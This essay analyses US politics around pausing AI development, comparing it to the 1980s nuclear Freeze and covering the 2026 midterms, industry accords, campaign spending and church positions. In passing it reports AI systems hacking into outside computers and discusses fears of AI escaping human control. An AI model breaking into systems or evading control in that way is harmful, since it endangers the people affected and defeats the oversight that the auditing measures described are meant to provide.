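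Judging by these sponsors, Republican lawmakers' support is fairly broad for testing and transparency but very limited for anything that could slow development. The Freeze had more Republican support in 1982, when seven Republicans on a single House committee voted for it against Reagan's wishes. The comparison is a little unfair, because Maloy and her colleagues had published their full text only two days before Hashim and colleagues counted its backers, and more Republicans may join. But the joint bills are weak evidence of support for a pause, because most of their sponsors have endorsed something else.

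### The Statement on Superintelligence

People outside Congress have crossed party lines to ask for more. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

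The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Mike Mullen, the top American military officer under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed, as did religious leaders and two of the best-known AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute's website listed about 134,000 signatures in 2026, compared with more than 30,000 for its 2023 pause letter.

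People could sign this sentence while expecting quite different things from it. Hardin (2026) collects comments on it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bengio explained what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to think the conditions could one day be met. The actor Stephen Fry thought that people could, by definition, neither understand nor control superintelligence, which would make the prohibition permanent. Stuart Russell, another leading AI scientist, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

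The statement also leaves out who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would measure scientific consensus, and whether the United States should stop if China does not. These omissions make it easier to sign, but a law or treaty would have to settle those questions. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The institute's own poll is a better measure of support for the statement, since 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

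Many of the same people worked on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which came out in March 2026. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 political, religious and union figures had met at a New Orleans hotel that January, not knowing who else was coming until they walked in. They produced 34 principles, which Bannon and the progressive group Public Citizen signed. The Project Liberty Institute also signed, but noted in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that some provisions on legal liability would "need elaboration" before they became policy.

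The Future of Life Institute has also worked with Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. In March 2026 he told state agencies to cooperate with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This work is useful and gives the institute a Republican ally, but it did not require DeSantis to take a position on superintelligence.

### Who belongs to the pause groups?

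Pause AI presents itself as nonpartisan and asks people to join over one issue, whatever their views on other issues. The "Freeze AI Now" walkout had progressive partners, and its supporters heard about AI alongside climate change and workers' rights. Team Human appeals to people who watch online video creators, many of whom may follow no political organisation. Humans First, the conservative group, does not support even a national moratorium on data centres, so it is not really a pause group.

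These descriptions are better evidence about organisers than about members. One clue to members' politics is that many early AI safety campaigners came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's own surveys have found far more people on the left than on the right. The people who joined Pause AI in September 2026 did so after frightening news stories, so their politics may be more mixed.

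The organisers also disagree about whether to keep the issue out of party politics. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes an "AI Safety" faction that thinks both parties must take up the issue, and a group of "AI Populists" who want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. The populists object mainly to who controls AI, rather than to the technology. They can work with Trump-supporting populists against data centres, but if they make resistance to AI companies a Democratic cause, those allies will have a reason to leave.

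### Why it is easier to block than to build

Blackburn and Markey only had to agree that the moratorium was worse than leaving things as they were. They could still disagree about what AI law should look like and support different state laws afterwards.

To pass a law of their own, an alliance has to settle many questions in one text. Suppose there are four: whether to override state laws, who tests the models, who pays for harm, and whether to wait for other countries. If the chosen answer to each satisfies 80 percent of members, and their views on one question are unrelated to their views on the rest, the share who are satisfied with everything is:

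0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Fewer than half would like the whole bill. These numbers are made up, and a real alliance would probably lose fewer members because people often vote for bills they partly dislike. But the losses grow with every issue a bill covers, which helps explain why so many people opposed the 269-page draft so quickly.

Campaign groups from left and right have agreed on a few measures they want from the government. In September 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a guarantee that states could go further, but did not ask for a pause. By December all three proposals in Congress would let states go further, while the FRONTIER Act still had no binding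 standards.

Although a pause in AI development sounds like blocking something, and campaigners use words such as "freeze" and "stop" for it, it would need a new law and somebody to enforce it. American companies are already free to train more powerful models, so development continues if Congress can't agree on a pause. In July 2025, by contrast, the Senate only had to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws for states to keep their laws. It didn't have to agree on anything else.

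Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy's draft would give an office the power to limit how fast AI improves without fixing the limit in advance, so its supporters don't have to agree on one. A lawmaker who wants a long pause and one who wants limits only as a last resort could both vote for it. The decision about the limit would then fall to the Commerce Department, whose secretary works for the president.

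## What party leaders and the 2026 elections have done to agreement on AI

A president who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible could leave those powers unused, so Trump's view of a slowdown matters a great deal. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that people could lose control of AI and that companies should develop new models more slowly. He proposed independent oversight of model development, regulation of the whole industry and an international agreement on rules. Two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, publicly agreed with him. Trump dismissed the idea the next day, and Democrats attacked his resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign, according to 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026).

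Party leaders were now taking opposing positions in public, which is how issues usually start to divide voters. But politicians within each party disagreed about how much to restrain AI, and Trump soon asked AI companies for something many campaigners wanted.

### The administration's case

Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead in AI and that he hoped it would stay ahead, because the country that won in AI would simply win. He blamed warnings about AI on unnamed people who, he said, were stirring up fears of things that would never happen.

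He could have made a better argument for his position. If the most capable AI gives whichever country has it a decisive military and economic advantage, a country that fell behind might never catch up, and an American pause would leave the Chinese government to decide how the world's most powerful systems behave. An AI that escaped human control in China would endanger Americans too. People who expect superintelligence soon have more reason to worry about who builds it than people who think of AI as ordinary software.

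This argument is strong against the United States pausing alone, but weaker against a joint pause with China. Trump could reply that China would cheat, as opponents of the Freeze said the Soviet Union would, and that a program running in a data centre is harder to spot than a missile.

Vice President JD Vance has put more weight on what AI could do for Americans. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, he said the administration's priorities were to keep the American lead, resist excessive regulation, prevent the use of AI for ideological censorship and make sure workers benefit. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Where the candidates stand on AI* that Vance seems to expect another industrial revolution, with more productive and better-paid workers, unless regulators or China get in the way. If he is right, a pause would delay higher wages and new industries.

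Vance also distrusts the companies. On 14 September he told reporters it was "a little bit weird" that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he did not name the companies or explain what they hoped to gain. The usual explanation is that they want protection from competitors. The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026) made this argument to conservative readers a week later, and Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion when the companies repeated their appeals in December.

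Rules can favour large firms. A $10 million safety audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 20 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Congress can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, as the Great American AI Act would have done for those with revenue below $500 million. A pause would be an odd way to protect the leading companies, because it would stop them from moving further ahead while others caught up.

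Vance's remark could still hurt campaigners because it directed suspicion of lobbyists and donors at the supporters of regulation. That suspicion weakened party cues in Robison's experiments, so it had seemed likely to help campaigners win over Republicans who dislike Silicon Valley. Those Republicans now have a reason to distrust the campaigners' proposals too.

Vance said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly". He said that Congress and the White House should agree on an approach, but he did not endorse a pause.

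### An accord with outside auditors

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump went further. After AI systems had hacked into outside computers, he gathered industry leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

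Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". The text is compatible with both views because it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

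The six companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, at a meeting with Trump's AI task force. By the end of the month, each would form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for those controls and would aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

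Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits, and regulators can punish an auditor who overlooks fraud. So far, an AI company that ignores its auditor's findings risks only its reputation and the president's goodwill.

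The accord may matter more as a signal to Republicans than as a safety measure. Republicans who want outsiders to check AI companies now agree with Trump, which should make it easier for Republican lawmakers to vote for a bill requiring such checks. But Trump has also given his supporters a way to worry about AI without wanting a slowdown, much as Reagan did with nuclear weapons when he endorsed a freeze that would come after arms reductions. A Republican senator can tell frightened constituents that the president has dealt with the problem.

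### What Democrats want instead

Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, one of the House Democrats' leading voices on AI, accuses the administration of treating even the most basic rules as a surrender to China. In Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, she points out that California's law on advanced AI has been in force since January and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there. This is a fair reply to the claim that any regulation would cost the United States its lead. But it is little evidence about the effects of a pause, because the law mostly requires companies to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents.

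Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would make companies report near misses as well as accidents. It would let the government order a company to fix or pause a model if the company had not done enough to prevent a catastrophe. The order would apply only to that model, so the bill falls well short of an AI pause.

Some Democrats want much more. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, called for a new cabinet-level agency and a ban on superintelligence, which resembles the bill from Sanders and Casar. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Matt Little, a House candidate in Minnesota, wanted a national ban on building data centres. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes Democrats as "all over the map", agreeing that the issue is urgent but lacking a common plan.

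They also disagree about whether the main problem is the technology or the billionaires who control it. Both groups can support rules for AI companies. But if the government took over the most powerful systems and ran them for the public's benefit, that might satisfy people who object to the billionaires, while people who fear losing control of AI would still want development to stop.

Industry money divides Democrats further. The AI industry's largest campaign network has a branch for Democratic candidates, and a pro-regulation group spent money in 2026 to defeat a sitting Democrat. By November, a voter who followed politics closely could tell that Democrats thought Trump was too soft on AI companies, but would have struggled to say what the party would do about a pause.

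### Whom voters trust

Polls from September suggest that voters did not see AI as either party's issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild describes, 42 percent trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AI was the unpopular Republican Party's best issue in the poll. Democrats led on all the others, including the economy (by 7 points), immigration (7) and the cost of living (8). If voters had just named the party they preferred in general, Democrats should have led on AI too.

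The averages hide a large division by age and a smaller one by gender. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 points among those under 30. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women.

AP-NORC's poll later that month also let people answer that they trusted neither party, and 39 percent did, making it the most common answer. Ortutay and Sanders report that roughly three in ten people in each party chose it. They interviewed a science teacher in Utah who complained that Trump would let AI companies "do whatever they want" but did not expect Democrats to do any better.

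Trump's own rating was poor. Labow reports that 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI, and Ortutay and Sanders that 67 percent disapproved. Some Republicans must have been among those who disapproved. Counting people who lean towards the party, Republicans make up perhaps 40 to 45 percent of adults. Even if nobody else approved, the share of Republicans who did would be at most:

31 ÷ 40 = 78 percent, or 31 ÷ 45 = 69 percent

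The true share is probably lower, because a few Democrats and independents usually approve of any president's policy. So Trump's supporters had heard his position on AI by then, and many had not adopted it. Polling ended on 28 September, the day before companies signed the accord, and the accord may have improved his rating since.

### Candidates and campaign money

The 2026 midterms were the first general election in which groups spent heavily over AI. Most of the money came from super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules.

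| Network or group | Who is behind it | What it did | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | Backed candidates of both parties who favoured light regulation | Lost three competitive races, won safe seats and one in Florida |
| Public First | Mainly Anthropic | Backed candidates of both parties who favoured safety rules | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
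| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | Opposed five candidates, including a Democrat | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Money from the AI industry therefore went to both sides, and the critics' biggest donor was an AI company. This lends some support to Vance's suspicion, although Anthropic could sincerely want rules that would also suit it.

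Public First had one branch for Democrats and another for Republicans, while Tomorrow Together attacked only Republicans. According to Gage, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance defeated all 11 of their combined targets. That total counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so they defeated ten people.

Several winners had made AI part of their campaigns. Before the election, El-Sayed called AI the most important issue and tied it to jobs and the cost of living. He beat the Republican Mike Rogers. Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored what Curi calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill, won a House seat in Colorado. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI transparency law, won in San Francisco, where Republicans had no chance. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won,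 although Leading the Future spent at least $3.2 million supporting Graham.

Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant (2026), *A generative election*. Curi reports that Public First and Leading the Future, the two networks that backed both parties, were more cautious and spent over $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertisements that mostly avoided mentioning AI. The networks' results are therefore a poor guide to what voters thought of AI, since many people who saw the advertisements could not have known that AI was the issue behind them.

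### Was it AI, or the swing to the Democrats?

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and winning a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Gage cites a later count of more than 40 House seats flipped. In a year that good for Democrats, a group that opposed vulnerable Republicans would have had a good record whatever its advertisements were about.

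Public First's results help to separate the effect of party from that of a candidate's position on AI, because it backed candidates of both parties who favoured safety rules. All four Democrats whom Gage names won, but only one of the five Republicans she names did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. If position on AI had mattered nearly as much as party, the Republicans should have done better.

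A House race in Florida is another example. Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won, which was a defeat for the AI industry's critics even though his party is more identified with restraining AI.

One defeat does not fit the national swing. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, lost in the best year for Democrats in decades. His defeat is weak evidence that AI affected the race, because he had nearly lost his seat in 2022, before AI was an issue.

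*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judges that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The county figures from Humans First suggest the same, since a shift of about 0.75 points near large data-centre projects would change the result only in a very close race. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives AI more credit, arguing that anger over data centres helped Democrats win key races, and Trahan thinks it is "obvious" that candidates who promised rules on AI won. They can point to an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But many of those voters would have chosen a Democrat regardless, and most of the Democrats who won would probably have won anyway.

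Politicians' beliefs about the election may matter more than what happened. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and promised to return in 2028. If members of Congress conclude that the industry's money can't save their seats, they will find it easier to vote against the industry, even if the election wasn't a fair test of the money's effect.

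### Fewer Republicans to persuade

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong AI safety law in early 2027. On election night, Democrats looked as if they might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and these could be easy to find if Republicans blame Trump for their losses. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump would keep his veto. Overriding it would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, if everybody voted. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a law, because he hates losing and the AI companies are toning down their opposition. The law Hashim has in mind would involve tests and approvals, not a pause.

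The election also removed some of the Republicans most likely to help. Susan Collins of Maine, who had joined Democrats in the amendment that saved state AI laws in 2025, lost her seat. Republican newcomers backed by Public First also lost. The Republicans who survived mostly represent safe Republican areas, where the main threat to them is a primary challenger, so they have less reason to court Democratic voters and more reason to avoid quarrelling with Trump. The Freeze also gained its House votes in 1982 mainly at the expense of Republicans.

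### The 2028 candidates

Trump can't run again, so Republicans will choose a new leader, who could change the party's position. Of the three Republicans on Stokel-Walker's list of leading potential candidates, Vance is closest to the president's view. Stokel-Walker calls him an "accelerationist who doesn't trust Silicon Valley". Marco Rubio is Trump's secretary of state, so it would be awkward for him to criticise the administration's policy.

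Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has more freedom, and he has used it to oppose federal attempts to override state AI laws and to tell Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute. Senator Josh Hawley, who isn't on the list, would be another Republican candidate in favour of stricter rules. Neither man has championed an AI pause. But if one of them attacked Vance over AI in the primaries, Republican voters would hear criticism of AI companies from a politician they trust, and that criticism would be harder to dismiss as Democratic.

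The Democrats on the list are Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Jon Ossoff, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg. Newsom's record as governor of California shows that a Democrat can be far from supporting a pause. In 2024 he vetoed a bill by Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. A year later he signed Wiener's milder transparency law. Harris spoke for the Biden administration at the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, but she asked governments to give as much attention to present harms, such as discrimination, as to the risk of human extinction. Voters might also divide over Harris herself if she were the nominee. Democrats and Republicans differed far more on Annenberg's question comparing her with Trump on AI regulation than on any question about regulation itself.

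All of these people have an incentive to say something about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, 42 percent of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important to them or their most important issue. But a policy on electricity bills might satisfy many of these voters.

### How far AI has followed the Freeze

The Democrats, the party more identified with restraint on AI, won in 2026, but this doesn't show that AI will avoid the Freeze's fate. The 2026 midterms are better compared with the elections of 1982 than with Mondale's defeat in 1984. After the midterms and referendums of 1982, Freeze campaigners also had good reason to think that their issue was helping Democrats, and Reagan still won 49 states two years later.

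Reagan and Trump both attacked a popular demand, suggested that sinister people were behind it, and offered a milder version of their own. Trump may have less influence over what comes next because, unlike Reagan in 1984, he will not be on the ballot in 2028.

Concern about AI has not become as partisan as the Freeze had by 1984. Democrats have not adopted a pause as party policy, and voters have no settled view of which party is better on AI. The demand for outside checks on AI companies has become less partisan, since a Republican president now asks for them himself. The parties seem to be dividing over a slowdown in particular, rather than over AI safety in general. In June, equal shares of each party wanted mandatory safety tests, but by September the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too quickly. Much of that gap probably opened before Trump's September remarks,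 so he may have reinforced the division more than he created it.

Winning could now speed this up, because Democrats who believe the issue of AI helped them will want to campaign on it again and will be able to use committee hearings and subpoenas to embarrass Trump over it. Republicans who hear about AI mainly from his accusers may come to see a slowdown as an attack on their party. The best chance of preventing this is probably a prominent Republican who asks for limits first, as Eisenhower did with nuclear tests in 1958.

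## Churches on nuclear weapons and on AI

Republicans could also hear calls for limits on AI from their clergy. Many people who would ignore a Democratic senator or a protest group listen to a minister every week, sometimes beside neighbours who vote differently. But clergy who take up a political cause risk annoying their listeners. Rotolo and Smith (2026) report in *How Americans Feel About Religion’s Influence in Government and Public Life* that most Americans want churches to stay out of politics. Religious leaders took that risk over nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, and researchers later studied how much difference their efforts made.

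### The Catholic bishops' letter of 1983

After their general meeting of November 1980, the American Catholic bishops set up a committee of five to write a letter on war and peace. Joseph Bernardin, who soon became archbishop of Chicago, chaired it. Its members included Thomas Gumbleton, who had co-founded the American branch of the Catholic peace group Pax Christi, and John O'Connor, a former chief chaplain of the navy. The committee produced drafts in June and November 1982 and a third the following spring. On 3 May 1983 the bishops approved the final letter, *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), by 238 votes to 9.

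The bishops reasoned from just-war principles, which Catholics have long used to judge when a government may fight and by what means:

1. Nobody may deliberately attack civilians. A government therefore may not use nuclear weapons against cities, even after an enemy has destroyed its own.
2. A war must have a reasonable hope of bringing about justice and peace, and must not do more harm than good. Nobody had shown that a nuclear war could stay limited, so the bishops could imagine no good reason to start one, on any scale.
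3. The United States could keep nuclear weapons for the time being to deter other countries, but only as a step towards disarmament.

The third conclusion is hard to reconcile with the other two. A nuclear threat works only if the enemy thinks the United States might carry it out, and the bishops had ruled out most ways of doing so. They relied partly on Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable on the way to disarmament. They also accepted that the defence of Europe might require nuclear weapons "for a time", as Pattison (2022) recounts in *Bishops wrestled with possibility of nuclear annihilation in pastoral letter*. In return, they wanted Americans to judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely. They recommended agreements with the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of new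 nuclear weapons, a proposal very close to the Freeze.

The White House tried to change the text. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser and a Catholic, wrote to Bernardin that the committee had misread American policy in its second draft and ignored the president's proposals for arms reductions. The third draft called for governments to "curb" new weapons instead of halting them, and officials publicly welcomed it. Their praise may have backfired, because it made the bishops look as if they had given in. At Chicago the bishops voted to put "halt" back. Clark did get his assurance that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such" into the final letter, although the bishops replied that attacks on military targets near cities could still kill enormous numbers of them.

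Some Catholics thought the bishops had gone much too far. Michael Novak, a conservative Catholic philosopher, wrote a rival statement, *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age*, which *National Review* published that spring. He argued that a government has a duty to protect innocent people from aggression, so a credible deterrent was an obligation rather than a temporary concession. Other critics said bishops knew no more about strategy than anybody else. Catholic pacifists, by contrast, complained that the bishops should have condemned deterrence altogether.

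The bishops answered the charge about expertise by distinguishing moral principles, which bound all Catholics, from their judgements about particular policies, on which Catholics could disagree. They also rejected the idea that the church "should not become involved in politics", since moral questions about nuclear war remain moral when governments make policy on them. Novak's objection was harder to answer, because the bishops' position allowed the United States to keep nuclear weapons but hardly ever to use them.

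### How Catholics responded

The bishops' letter seems to have changed Catholic opinion a good deal, but only for about a year. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, compared answers to the General Social Survey, a national survey, from just before the letter and a year later. He found that the share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on defence had risen by about 20 percentage points. Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, also found a sharp Catholic reaction against military spending. It was strongest among Catholics with close ties to their church, who had tended to be more nationalistic than other Catholics in earlier decades. Their views on other kinds of government spending hardly changed, so they had not simply become more liberal.

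The change did not last. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were only 5 points more likely than Protestants to think the United States spent too much on defence, about the same difference as before the letter.

There are also doubts about the rise itself. The survey sampled different people each year and measured views on military spending, whereas the bishops had written mainly about nuclear weapons. The researchers Kenski and Lockwood found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants on only one of the three wordings of the question used in 1984, and concluded that the two groups did not disagree much. Wald thinks this wording was simply the most precise. He may be right, but a change of opinion that appears under only one wording is not well established.

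Most Catholics may never have encountered the letter directly, so the bishops' first problem was what Zaller calls reception, which comes before acceptance. A survey in the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, found that only 10 percent of parishioners had learned of the letter from the pulpit. Four years after it came out, fewer than a third of Catholics said they were familiar with it. In 1989 only 28 percent had heard their pastor talk about nuclear disarmament, compared with more than 70 percent for abortion.

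Wald also cites studies which found that knowing the letter came from the bishops made people neither more nor less likely to accept its message. This is evidence against the idea that clergy can persuade people whom ordinary campaigners can't. If their authority adds little, their main advantage is that they can speak to millions of people every Sunday, and few of them used it in 1983. Most Catholics voted for Reagan in 1984.

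### Evangelicals and the Freeze

Billy Graham, the best-known American evangelist, asked for more than the bishops did. In 1979 he began calling for the countries that had nuclear weapons to agree to destroy them all. He repeated this call at a church peace conference in Moscow in May 1982, and made clear that he did not support unilateral disarmament. Critics accused him of letting the Soviet government use him, especially after he said he had not personally seen religious persecution there.

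Jerry Falwell, the Baptist minister who led the conservative group Moral Majority, campaigned against the Freeze. The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which had 3.5 million members, took no position. Its Washington staff thought this was why Reagan agreed to address its convention in Orlando on 8 March 1983. He told the delegates that a freeze would be "a very dangerous fraud", called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and asked them not to treat the two superpowers as equally at fault.

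Two months later Gallup polled 1,540 adults for the NAE, as Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* describes. About 260 of them were evangelicals, so the margin of error for that group is around 6 points. Among evangelicals, 60 percent favoured an immediate, verifiable freeze by both countries and 18 percent opposed it. Among everybody else, 75 percent were in favour and 16 percent against. Much of the difference comes from evangelicals who had no opinion. Counting only people who gave one, support was:

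Evangelicals: 60 ÷ (60 + 18) = 77 percent

Others: 75 ÷ (75 + 16) = 82 percent

So Reagan's speech had not turned most evangelicals against a freeze, though there is no earlier poll to show whether it changed some of their minds. Only 41 percent of evangelicals approved of his handling of nuclear arms, about the same as in the general public, while 26 percent disapproved and 33 percent had no opinion.

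Christianity Today treats these results as a contradiction in evangelicals' minds. But 60 and 41 add up to 101, so as few as 1 percent of evangelicals need have supported both the freeze and Reagan's policy. The overlap was probably much larger, and the poll suggests why evangelicals, like other Americans, could favour a freeze in principle and still trust Reagan. Some 76 percent of evangelicals did not believe the Soviets would allow inspections, and only 15 percent would have supported a freeze by the United States alone. More than half thought that American inferiority in nuclear weapons carried a greater risk of war than the arms race did.

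Robert Dugan, the Washington director of the National Association of Evangelicals, took the mixed results as a reason for evangelical leaders to stay neutral. The National Council of Churches, which represented mostly more liberal Protestants, and the Catholic bishops had endorsed a nuclear freeze. Church leaders were divided, although majorities of evangelicals and of other Americans agreed.

### What the Vatican has asked for on AI

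In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova* ("Ancient and New"), a note on AI that Pope Francis had approved. *Antiqua et nova* argues that AI can imitate some of what human intelligence produces but cannot take moral responsibility, so people must answer for what it does. It calls on governments to ban weapons that kill without human control, and takes seriously researchers' warnings that such weapons might threaten humanity's survival. It does not ask anyone to stop developing more capable AI.

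Leo XIV, who became pope that May, has gone further. He devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, to AI. Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that he used it to call for robust regulation and a slowdown. In late September 2026, reporters asked him about AI going rogue, a worry Trump had called a "hoax". Leo replied that he slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and "can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen."

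A month later Leo urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, as Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. He also said people had a responsibility to guide AI, change it and "when necessary, reject its applications". He thought a reliable system was worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody could foresee or control.

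Leo presented the encyclical in May 2026 alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) includes a photograph of them together. Olah's presence helped the Vatican talk to Silicon Valley, but it also gave opponents a way to link the pope to a company that Vance's supporters already suspect of wanting rules for its own benefit. Leo seems aware of this danger, because he told reporters he did not think experts were raising fears for financial gain.

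American bishops have asked for less than the pope. In the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), several of them asked Congress to regulate AI according to ethical principles.

### Evangelicals, Southern Baptists and interfaith groups

Evangelical leaders close to Trump have warned about superintelligence without asking for a slowdown. Johnnie Moore, who had advised Trump's first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, who had spoken at his first inauguration, wrote to the president in May 2025. The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they told Trump that the United States must win the AI race and that they did not want the AI revolution to slow. But they opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows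 how to control". They asked him to set up an advisory council that would include religious people and ethicists.

These requests conflict if companies learn to build such machines before they learn to control them. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, the letter does not say what the United States should do in that case if China continues, so a Republican politician could quote it to support either stopping or racing.

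The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which was neutral on the Freeze, joined other faith leaders in 2025 in opposing a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate later voted down. The NAE's *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* gives its reasons, including the harm that unregulated AI could do to children, families and workers. When Republicans tried to revive the moratorium that November, the NAE's president, Walter Kim, signed another letter, published by ARI (2025). Other signers included the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group, two leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and more than a dozen rabbis. The signers said they wanted "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos" and supported a strong federal framework that would leave states free to act.

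In 2023, Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, passed a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) explains that such resolutions show what Southern Baptists broadly agree on but do not bind any member. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists the 11 resolutions of June 2026, none of which is about AI policy. The nearest one affirms that digital tools can't replace meeting in church. That same month, Southern Baptist leaders issued the Brentwood Statement, advice for pastors on using AI in their work, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026).

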